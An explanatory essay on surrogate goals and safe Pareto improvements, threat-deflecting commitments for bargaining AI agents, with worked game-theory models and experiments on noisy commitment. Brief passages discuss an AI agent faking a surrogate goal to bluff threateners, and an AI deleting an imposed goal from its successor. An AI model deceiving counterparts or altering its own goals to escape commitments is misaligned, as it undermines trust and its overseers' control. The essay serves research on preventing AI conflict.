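# When a surrogate goal must be verifiable by the other party, and how to make it credible

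## What a surrogate goal is and what it is meant to do

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person or organisation gives an agent so that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of what the person or organisation actually values. The extra goal concerns something harmless, so they lose nothing important if the threatener carries out the threat. The idea comes from research on how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another, but the reasoning is ordinary bargaining theory.

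The principal is the person or body whose real interests are at stake. The target is the agent that receives the threat. It may be the principal itself or something acting for it, such as a lawyer, a government commission or an AI system. The threatener demands something and says it will do harm if the target refuses.

### Threats, and why anyone carries them out

A shopkeeper who tells a competitor "if you cut your prices, I'll cut mine" may only be describing what would pay him anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) distinguished such announcements from threats to do something the threatener has no incentive to do, before the event or after it. His examples include calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages and bumping a car that won't yield the right of way. The surrogate-goal literature uses "threat" in this narrow sense: an act that harms the target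 and that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. This excludes a firm that runs hostile advertisements because they bring in customers. The firm gains from the advertisements themselves, so no change in the target's goals will give it a reason to stop.

Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Threats can still end in harm because a threatener who wants to be believed must bind itself in advance, and the target can bind itself too. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where a letter binds its writer on signing but the other person learns of it only when the post arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they hold incompatible positions and neither can retreat. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems,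 describes a modern version in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same.

Misjudgement alone can lead to a threat being carried out. The threatener may overestimate how easily the target will give in, or the target may mistake a real commitment for a bluff. Once the target has refused, both sides would prefer to call off the threat, but they may fail to agree on how, because different ways of doing so lead to different outcomes. The threatener then carries out the threat, which harms both sides and no longer serves any purpose.

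### Deflecting the threat

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) introduced the device with a deliberately odd example. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Her utility function, U, scores outcomes by how much she wants them. She changes it to U′ = U + V, where V gives a very bad score to the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If V has enough weight, Bob can put the same pressure on her by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

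*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner has handed such decisions to an AI agent, and instructs it to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the rival loses $100 and the owner is unharmed.

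A surrogate goal does not make the target less likely to give in. Alice may still hand over her money, because by her new standards the sphere would be a disaster, and Baumann wants her to respond to threats as she did before the change. The benefit comes entirely from cases where the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

Suppose leaving the market would cost the owner $150, the advertisements would do $400 of damage, the agent gives in seven times out of ten, and the rival always follows through after a refusal. Without the surrogate goal, the owner's expected loss from a threat is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 400, or $225. With it, the expected loss is 0.7 × 150, or $105. The rival does equally well either way, because it still gets the market seven times in ten and pays $100 the other three. More generally, if the target concedes with probability *p* and the harm would be *h*,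 the surrogate goal saves the principal (1 − *p*) × *h* per threat, so it saves nothing if the target always concedes.

Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't solve extortion itself. A malicious agent can still collect resources by making threats, and may grow more powerful that way. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment to never give in, does not make the threatener worse off. They also see an advantage over buying the threatener off with a fixed payment. To set the payment, the principal would have to estimate how the bargaining would otherwise have gone, which a surrogate goal does not require.

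### Baumann's requirements

Not every harmless extra goal will do. Baumann lists several conditions:

- Non-interference: the surrogate goal should not change what the agent does when nobody is threatening it, which is why he picks an object that almost never occurs, or else a goal that switches on only in response to a threat.
- Separation from the original goal: one act should not violate both, so "prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate for Alice's survival.
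- Credibility: the threatener has to believe in the change, because it picks what to threaten by what it believes about the target.
- Threatener-neutrality: threats against the agent should be exactly as attractive to make as they were before.

Neutrality is the least obvious of these. Death threats are illegal and threats to manufacture platinum spheres presumably are not, so Alice's change might invite more extortion than she faced before. If the change instead made threats less rewarding, threateners might punish Alice by attacking her original goal, to discourage such moves. Avoiding both risks is hard, because the price of platinum moves and some threateners can get hold of it more easily than others. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate whose exposure to threats rises and falls with that of the original goal. Burning money meets this condition well, at least where the original threat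 was also to spend money.

The conditions can also conflict. Baumann observed in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that onlookers have little evidence of an agent's surrogate goal if the agent never acts on it in ordinary life.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Such a change is normally easier to recognise if you know what would have happened without it, but parties who are bargaining often don't know this or disagree about it.

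Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. In their version, if one player dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they lose 9 each. Suppose each player expects to dare while the other swerves. A deal that both would accept must then give each of them at least 5, or 10 in total, but no outcome of the game gives them more than 6 in total. Even players who expect less than 5 have a reason to claim that they expect 5.

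A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem. It is a change to how a game is played that, under stated assumptions, leaves every party at least as well off however the game would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the first formal account in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their opening example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to an expert commission, which can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war, which even brilliant strategists may fail to avoid.

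The two parliaments can do better without predicting what their commissions would decide. They tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so a commission that would have yielded should still yield, and one that would have demanded should still demand. A clash of demands that would have led to war now harms neither country. Calling this "safe" depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both seem to me mild assumptions about competent negotiators, though a commission that knows the war is imaginary might be tempted to break the second.

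In the desert example, the countries make a joint agreement. Each country's instruction has to be conditional on the other's, since otherwise one of them could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. With a surrogate goal, Alice changes only her own goals, without any agreement from Bob.

 

Bob finds that a different threat now serves him equally well. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the one-sided case this way: the target adopts the surrogate goal, and the threatener switches to the surrogate threat whenever he would lose less by carrying it out than by carrying out the original one. If the threatener doesn't switch, nothing improves. Under a joint agreement, each side needs assurance about the other, while in the one-sided case the target has to prove that it has adopted the surrogate goal.

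### Where the idea came from

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Baumann named them in a 2017 post. Oesterheld and Conitzer published a formal treatment in 2021 and a journal version in 2022. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, then widened the definition of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to cover any transformation of the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were.

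The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He considered an AI with the utility function U = V + W, where V stands for true human values (in Baumann's formula, V stands for the surrogate). W makes the appearance of a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible event. An extortionist would then threaten to write the string. W would also help if a hardware fault reversed the sign of the utility function, because the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper rather than with the things people most dread.

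Yudkowsky concluded that this would fail. The AI could work out that the paper would appear only because its own utility function penalizes it, and so have a reason to delete W from its successor. Baumann replies that the agent must also commit to not changing its goals again, perhaps by valuing the new utility function for its own sake. He admits it is unclear how to build such a commitment, since a complete ban on changing goals could also block changes made for good reasons.

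### Changing a goal, keeping it and showing it

Adopting a goal is different from committing to it, because an agent can sincerely adopt a goal and drop it the next day. Schelling describes commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Verification is different from both and means a check, by the counterpart or someone the counterpart trusts, that does not rely on the agent's word.

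Schelling's own example has all of these. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to persuade the seller that $16,000 is his limit. Saying so proves little, so he makes a bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his incentive has changed. The bet is irrevocable, which keeps him from changing his mind, and it is on record, which lets the seller confirm it.

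The tactic weakens if any part is missing. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, in which case the change was real but did not last. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has limited his own options for nothing, and the sale may fall through.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's model assumes that the commissions must follow their instructions, as if under contract, and that each can see the other's, so these difficulties don't arise. Outside the model, seeing the other side's instructions is often the hard part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, compare a changed utility function with promises that are ex post verifiable, meaning that others can detect a breach by watching what the parties do. For example, anyone can see whether a country sent its army. But to confirm that a representative is pursuing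 different goals, an outsider seems to need a clear view of how the representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think outsiders can't get that view when the decisions take place in the minds of the people with a stake in the outcome.

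## How sure the threatener must be before it changes target

An outsider who can't see how a target makes decisions has to guess what the target cares about, and the guess can be wrong. In Baumann's example, Bob will threaten to make the platinum sphere if he thinks Alice dreads it, even if she never changed her goals. Combining what the target did with what the threatener believes gives four cases:

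| | The threatener believes in the surrogate goal | The threatener doesn't believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| **The target really adopted it** | It threatens the surrogate goal. The target gives in as often as before, and a refusal does the principal no harm. | It threatens the original goal. The target still cares about that goal and responds as before. |
| **The target only pretends** | It threatens the surrogate goal. The target has no reason to give in, and a refusal does no harm. | It threatens the original goal, as it would have done anyway. |

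A real change that nobody believes sounds dangerous, because a target with altered goals might mishandle an ordinary threat. Baumann's answer is that Alice has added a goal without giving up the old one, so she reacts to a death threat just as she did before. The change fails to help her, but it doesn't hurt her either. (This stops being true if she also changes how she responds to death threats, which is one of the remedies below.)

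The target does best if it only pretends to have a surrogate goal and the threatener believes it, because it then loses neither the resources nor anything it values. The threatener can work this out too, so it has a reason to doubt any surrogate goal it hears about.

### The belief threshold

Belief comes in degrees, and a small model shows how much of it a surrogate goal needs. The numbers are only an illustration.

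A threatener wants a prize worth *g*. The target gives in to an original threat with probability *q*. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, which lowers its payoff by *c*ₒ for an original threat and *c*ₛ for a surrogate threat. The threatener thinks the surrogate goal is real with probability *p*. The target gives in to a surrogate threat with the same probability *q* if the goal is real, and never if it is fake.

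The model assumes that threateners always follow through. Binding themselves in advance is one way to make this believable. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists three others: putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds reputation, since following through on one threat makes the next easier to believe. The model describes a threatener who already has a reason like these to follow through.

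The expected value of each threat to the threatener is then:

- Original threat: *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *c*ₒ
- Surrogate threat: *p* × *q* × *g* − (1 − *p* × *q*) × *c*ₛ

The threatener prefers the surrogate threat when

*p* > [*q*(*g* + *c*ₒ) − *c*ₒ + *c*ₛ] / [*q*(*g* + *c*ₛ)]

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the target gives in to 60% of original threats, and carrying one out costs 20. An original threat is then worth 52 to the threatener, and the threshold depends on the cost of the surrogate threat as follows:

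| Cost of carrying out the surrogate threat | Belief needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 0 | 87% |

If the two threats take the same resources and offer the same gain, a threatener with any doubt that the surrogate goal is real will target the original goal, because the surrogate threat has an extra way to fail. Even complete certainty only makes the threatener indifferent, as Oesterheld and colleagues note about their own version, so the rival in their example might still choose the advertising.

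Making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper fixes this if the threatener has no doubts. The 2019 research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit, shows that the surrogate threat then weakly dominates the original one, meaning that it does at least as well however the target responds, and sometimes better. A rational threatener would therefore never pick the original. This argument requires full belief, however. If the threatener in the example above is only 95% sure, it won't switch to a surrogate threat that costs 19 instead of 20.

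Even if carrying out a surrogate threat costs nothing, the threatener must be about 87% sure of the surrogate goal before it changes target. Carrying out an original threat costs it 20, but this happens only after a refusal, or 40% of the time, so removing the cost saves it 8 on average. Before that cost, an original threat wins it 60 on average. Each percentage point of doubt about the surrogate goal lowers the expected winnings from a surrogate threat by 0.6, so about 13 points of doubt cancel the saving.

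Discounts on surrogate threats help more when the original threat is expensive to carry out, so a threatener who can do harm cheaply must be surest that the surrogate goal is real before it changes target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which someone can destroy $10,000 of another person's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to. If the victim gives in 60% of the time, she must be about 87% sure the surrogate goal is real to switch to a surrogate threat that costs half as much, and about 67% sure to switch to one that costs nothing.

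### Compensating a doubtful threatener

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines the target's commitment so that it includes the discount. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 2, a surrogate threat that costs 10 gets the same response as an original threat that costs 20. The target can follow this policy without acquiring a new goal.

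DiGiovanni's standard case sets α barely above 1, which gives the threatener a slight reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Neither side has a reason to change its demands, though the threatener might increase its demands very slightly. If the threatener isn't sure that the target will behave this way, DiGiovanni suggests a higher α to compensate the threatener for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work.

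The model gives the size of this compensation. With the same prize, concession rate and original cost as before, the ratio has to be at least:

| How sure the threatener is | Cost ratio α needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 4.6 |
| below 87% | no ratio is high enough |

A few percentage points of doubt are easy to offset, but larger doubts quickly become harder to offset. A threatener less than 87% sure of the surrogate goal would change target only if it gained something from carrying out the surrogate threat. The target would then be rewarding people for following through on their threats against it.

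Compensation also makes threatener-neutrality harder to achieve. With a cost ratio of 2, a threatener who is 94% sure expects to earn about 52 from the surrogate threat, the same as from an original threat before the change, while one who is completely sure expects 56. So a discount that just compensates the less certain threatener makes threats more profitable for the certain one. It can also attract new threateners. If the prize is worth only 10, an original threat loses the threatener 2 on average, but a fully believed surrogate threat at half the cost earns 2.

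A target that faces many threateners may not be able to set a different ratio for each. If it sets the ratio high enough for the most sceptical, it gives the rest more incentive to switch to the surrogate than they need. Good evidence that the surrogate goal is real therefore not only helps move threats to a harmless object but also lets the target keep α close to 1.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda raises a related worry. Once an agent really cares about its surrogate goal, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, and then to protect that one too. Each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the one before. If each surrogate halved what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat, three surrogates would reduce that loss from 20 to 2.5. The agent could end up giving away far more than with one surrogate goal.

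### Giving in less often to original threats

The target can instead make the original threat less attractive. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest committing the agent to give in slightly or much less often to threats against the original goal, while responding to surrogate threats as before.

If the two threats cost the same, the belief threshold is the concession rate for original threats divided by the rate for surrogate threats. Suppose the target gives in to 60% of surrogate threats but only 50% of original ones. The threatener then needs to be 83% sure, instead of the 100% required when the rates are equal. If the target gives in to only 30% of original threats, 50% is enough. The remedies can also be combined. If the target gives in to 50% of original threats and the surrogate threat costs half as much as the original, the threshold is 76%.

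This seems to solve the problem without rewarding extortion, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the threatener may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. The target would then have changed how it handles real threats and gained nothing.

Suppose the principal loses 100 if the target gives in and 300 if the threatener carries out an original threat. Without a surrogate goal, the target gives in 60% of the time and the principal loses 180 on average. If the threatener switches to the surrogate threat, the average loss falls to 60. But if the target gives in to only 50% of original threats and the threatener makes one anyway, the average loss rises to 200. If the target gives in to only 30%, it rises to 240. Resisting original threats more firmly therefore means the threatener can be less sure of the surrogate goal and still switch, but it increases the principal's loss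 if the threatener doesn't switch.

The threatener also has to know about the lower concession rate. If it still expects the target to give in 60% of the time, its threshold stays at 100%. So the target must make credible both the surrogate goal and its new firmness about the original one.

A doubtful threatener also ends up worse off than before. Suppose it is 90% sure that the surrogate goal is real, and the target gives in to 50% of original threats. It will choose the surrogate threat, which it expects to be worth about 45, whereas an original threat used to be worth 52. A large enough discount would have left it no worse off by its own estimate. Baumann's concern about provoking punishment therefore applies to this remedy.

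### Costs that only the threatener knows

In practice, the target often won't know what downsides each threat has for the threatener, although we have assumed so far that it does. For example, the threatener may know that a particular act would damage its reputation or that its allies would object, while the target has no idea. Baumann observes that a surrogate goal can then seem to the target like the better thing to threaten when it is actually worse given what the threatener knows.

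Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threat in two steps. The target first decides whether to hand over an amount *R*. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat, which does the target harm *T*, or drops it. If both sides knew that following through would leave the threatener worse off, the target would refuse and the threatener would drop the threat. So Baumann gives the threatener a private payoff from following through, which may be positive, for instance because following through helps its reputation. The target gives in only if *R* is smaller than *T* times the chance that this payoff is at least zero. If *R* is 100 and *T* is 300, the target gives in when it puts that chance above one third. Otherwise it refuses, and sometimes suffers the harm.

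Baumann then adds a surrogate goal and assumes that the threatener fully believes in it. The threatener now has a private payoff from carrying out each threat, and it targets the surrogate goal when the payoff from the surrogate threat is higher. The principal's gain is the chance that a threat is carried out, multiplied by *T* and by the chance that the threatener prefers the surrogate threat.

The loss comes through bargaining, which Baumann models with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If *C* is the threatener's cost of following through and *k*, between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the threat, the target pays *k*(*T* − *C*)/2. Each unit by which the surrogate goal lowers *C* therefore raises the payment by *k*/2.

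In his example, each private payoff follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the target can choose how much higher the average is for the surrogate threat. His formulas give these values:

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss, in multiples of *k*/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.01 |

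The target loses bargaining power even when neither threat is easier on average, because the threatener can now choose whichever threat suits it better. Each further increase in the advantage of threatening the surrogate goal deflects fewer additional threats, at a greater loss to the target. Baumann notes that without private information, an infinitesimal advantage would be enough to make the threatener switch to the surrogate.

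Baumann concludes that for some values of the harm and the other quantities, no surrogate goal may be worth adopting, however attractive or unattractive it is to threaten. This seems slightly too strong for his own example. If the target makes surrogate threats very unattractive, the few threateners who still prefer them will mostly do so by a tiny margin, so the target loses almost nothing from each deflected threat. But such a surrogate goal would hardly ever deflect a threat. When the potential harm is large, as it is in the cases that motivate this research, Baumann thinks the gain could well outweigh the lost bargaining power.

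The model already assumes that the threatener fully believes the surrogate goal is real, so proving it doesn't help with any of this, but choosing the surrogate goal well does. Baumann's example treats the two private payoffs as independent, but a threatener who would rather not spend $100 on advertisements probably feels much the same about burning $100. If the two payoffs had a correlation of 0.9, the target could deflect 92% of threats with less than a third of the bargaining loss in the table.

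### When the threatener dislikes uncertainty

The threatener may also be unsure how vulnerable the surrogate goal is, because it has long experience with people who fear for their lives or businesses but none with people who fear platinum spheres. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) examines how much this uncertainty matters. He uses "vulnerability" broadly, to include how much the target cares, the resources needed to carry out the threat, and whether third parties would punish the threatener for doing so.

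How sure the threatener must be depends on its attitude to risk. If its payoff rises in proportion to vulnerability, it will switch to the surrogate goal when that goal is even slightly more vulnerable on average than the original. A risk-seeking threatener may switch even when the surrogate goal is less vulnerable on average. But if picking an invulnerable victim would be very bad for the threatener, and extra vulnerability beyond some point adds little, uncertainty makes the surrogate goal a less attractive target.

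In Baumann's example, such a threatener has a payoff of 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the target's vulnerability. The payoff drops steeply as *x* approaches zero and levels off as *x* grows. He assumes that the threatener's estimates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, and its estimate for the surrogate goal has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the surrogate goal has to look about 1.3 times as vulnerable on average for the threatener to switch targets. With a standard deviation of 1, it has to look about 2.7 times as vulnerable.

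The target probably can't do much about the spread of these estimates, since the uncertainty is the threatener's. Baumann expects that the target can mostly just shift the average, and that it would have to overshoot and lose bargaining power, possibly a lot. He also says it isn't clear that real situations produce payoffs like these.

The belief model gives some reason for optimism, because doubt about the surrogate goal only lowers the threatener's chance of winning the prize. If a failed threat loses the threatener the same amount against either target, both threats lead to a gain of 100 or a loss of 20, so a cautious threatener and a reckless one have the same threshold. Baumann's extra penalty appears when vulnerability affects more than this chance, such as how much the threatener can extract or how much it can lose from a mistaken threat. Better information about the target would then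 help by both raising the threatener's belief in the surrogate goal and narrowing its range of estimates.

### Switching without proof

A threatener can be confident that a surrogate goal is real without having checked. If it is gullible or has misread the target, a bluff is enough. In the example with a harm of 300, the principal loses nothing if the threatener falls for the bluff, compared with 60 with a real surrogate goal that the threatener believes in and 180 with no surrogate goal. Baumann raises the possibility that pretending to have a surrogate goal might be better than adopting one, but objects that Bob might see through the pretence and threaten the original goal.

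Even a bluff that works at first becomes less convincing each time the target refuses a surrogate threat. Suppose a threatener is 95% sure that the surrogate goal is real, makes a surrogate threat and is refused. A target with a real surrogate goal would refuse 40% of the time and a bluffer would always refuse, so the threatener's confidence should fall to 88%. A second refusal lowers it to 75%. At half the cost, where the threshold is 94%, one refusal is enough to make the threatener target the original goal again. The same happens to an honest target that refuses for its own reasons, because the threatener can't tell its refusal from a bluffer's.

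Proof also seems unnecessary if the threatener loses little by trying the surrogate threat first. Bob could threaten to make the sphere and see whether Alice pays. If she doesn't, he can still threaten her life, so even a very sceptical threatener might find this worth trying.

The surrogate goal was supposed to help only when Alice refuses, but after a refusal Bob threatens the original goal. Suppose Alice has a settled view of his demand, so that if she refuses when he threatens the sphere, she also refuses when he threatens her life. She gives in 60% of the time, as before, and Bob carries out the original threat the other 40%, so the surrogate goal has changed nothing. If she decides independently each time, Bob's second threat may succeed after the first fails, and the chance that she gives in rises from 60% to 84%. She suffers the original harm less often, but extortion becomes more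 profitable.

A surrogate goal works as intended only if the threatener treats a refusal as final. It will do so only if it thinks that the target really cared about the surrogate threat and would refuse the original threat too. In the model with settled views, this means the threatener must have been at least 87% sure that the surrogate goal was real before it made the surrogate threat, the same threshold as when the surrogate threat uses none of its resources. Trying the surrogate threat first and then falling back on the original succeeds against exactly the same targets as making the original threat alone. After a refusal, the threatener therefore faces the same choice between relying on the surrogate threat and relying on the original as it did at the start. If trying the surrogate threat takes few resources, a sceptical threatener will make it, but will still turn to the original threat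 if the target refuses.

A threatener might also hedge by making both threats at once. Baumann warns that this can happen even if Alice cares more about the sphere than about her life, since Bob may want his threat to be as big as possible. If the threatener loses 20 for each part it carries out, a combined threat would beat the original one only if it raised the target's concession rate from 60% to about 66%. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one where a larger sphere is worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can make the sphere bigger instead of also threatening Alice's life. This helps if the threatener wants more leverage, but not if it doubts that Alice cares about spheres at all.

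## When a hidden or half-seen commitment still works

A threatener who doubts a surrogate goal faces an old problem in game theory, where one side has committed to a course of action and the other side can't see the commitment clearly, or at all. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling said a commitment is worth making only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it.

The Soviet Union seems to have met only the first condition. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, mentions Cold War control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger, allowing retaliation for a nuclear attack with very little human involvement. Such a system suits deterrence because outsiders can understand it and it doesn't depend on anyone's resolve to retaliate. But the Soviet government told outsiders little about its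 system, and an enemy can't be deterred by a system it has never heard of. The system might still have been useful at home, since leaders who trust a machine to strike back after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

An unseen surrogate goal doesn't even have that use, since the threatener simply goes on targeting the original goal.

### Bagwell's example

Half-seen commitments are harder to analyse. The standard model of commitment comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The rival sees the choice and adjusts, so the leader can pick the output that draws the best response. von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, put the benefit in general terms. A leader who can commit to any strategy, including a randomised one, does at least as well as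 in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy.)

This advantage depends on moving first and also on the other side seeing the move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

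| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

S stands for Stackelberg and C for Cournot, whose model has both firms choosing at the same time. In that case, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, so the follower does best by also choosing C, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, it does best by copying that choice, so the leader commits to S and gets 5.

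Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, which is right 99% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader plays S, it should treat a signal of C as one of the rare errors and play S anyway. But then the leader can secretly play C and collect 6. The follower can work this out, so it can't be sure of S. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, both play C and the follower ignores the signal. The leader gets 4, the same as if the follower couldn't see its choice at all.

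Bagwell showed that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. A follower who is already certain what the leader will do ignores any evidence about it, so the leader has no reason to keep its word.

### What randomising saves

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

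In the example, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C the other 1%. A signal of C is now as likely to come from a real C as from an error, so the follower can't ignore it. After seeing that signal, the follower is indifferent between its actions and plays C about half the time. This risk of a bad response is just enough to remove the leader's incentive to play C more often. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost as much as under perfect observation.

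Other levels of accuracy give these values:

| Accuracy of the signal | How often the leader plays S | How often the follower plays S despite a signal of C | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 75% | up to 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium needs a signal at least 75% accurate. With a slightly worse signal, the leader's payoff drops straight to 4, because the leader then does better by playing C even if the follower always obeys the signal.

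The equilibrium where both play C also exists at every level of accuracy, so the players could end up there. Van Damme and Hurkens applied a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria, built from work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and found that they would choose the one that favours the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to many leaders and followers. They found that in games without coincidental ties in the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes of perfect observation always approximately survives a small amount of noise.

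Learning does not always lead to the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations whose members gradually shift to strategies that earn more. Only one of their processes always reaches that outcome, and it assumes an infinite population that continually moves towards the best reply to current play. Oechssler and Schlag consider its assumptions about information somewhat unrealistic. In finite populations where members occasionally try something at random, play settles almost entirely on C once the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which is 100 members for a 1% error rate.

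Oechssler and Schlag also mention a 1996 result by Brigitte Adolph that restores the advantage if leaders sometimes fail to carry out their own choices. If a leader fails to do so 5% of the time and the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a signal of C more often means that the leader actually played C than that the signal is wrong. The follower then has a reason to act on the signal, even if it is sure what the leader intended.

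### People who took the signal at face value

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. They split the students into three groups of 20 leaders and 20 followers each, and changed partners every round so that no pair met twice. If both players chose S, the leader earned 4.80 Deutschmarks and the follower earned 2.40. A follower could punish a leader for choosing S by playing C, which cut the leader's earnings to 1.60 but also cut the follower's own to 0.80.

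One group saw the leader's choice directly. In the other two, the leader hid the choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The experimenters then wrote a signal on the envelope. The chip determined whether the signal was true, with a 1% chance of a false signal in one group and a 10% chance in the other. Another 22 students played the noisier version for ten rounds.

| Error rate | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
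|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A 10% error rate discouraged leaders from choosing S at first, but they returned to it as they learned that followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's choice. In the noisy groups, followers answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% in the group without noise.

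The group without noise did worse than the group with 1% noise, which Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom. Their results count against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, at least when players have only two actions. But chance alone produced the errors in their experiment. No leader could tamper with the envelope, whereas a target that wants to fake a surrogate goal will try to influence what the threatener sees.

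### When looking has a cost

Accurate evidence of a commitment can go unused if checking it has a cost. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to check it, and a leader who expects no check has no reason to keep the commitment. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games even a small cost of checking leaves the leader with the same payoff as if nobody could check. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

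In an earlier experiment, published in 2004, Morgan and Várdy let followers pay to see the leader's move. Commitment kept most of its value when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose, which is not how the equilibrium required them to behave.

It also matters whether the follower can choose how closely to look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest where the follower pays for a more or less precise signal. This game has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

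For a surrogate goal, the cost of checking is a serious obstacle because the threatener gains little from it. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a threat against the original goal is worth 52 to the threatener. A surrogate threat that costs 19 instead of 20 is worth 52.4 if the goal is certainly real, so the threatener would pay at most 0.4 to find out. Even if the surrogate threat cost half as much as the original, the threatener would pay at most 4. The principal might save 120 on average when the threatener switches, so it should expect to pay for the check, including the threatener's time and expertise.

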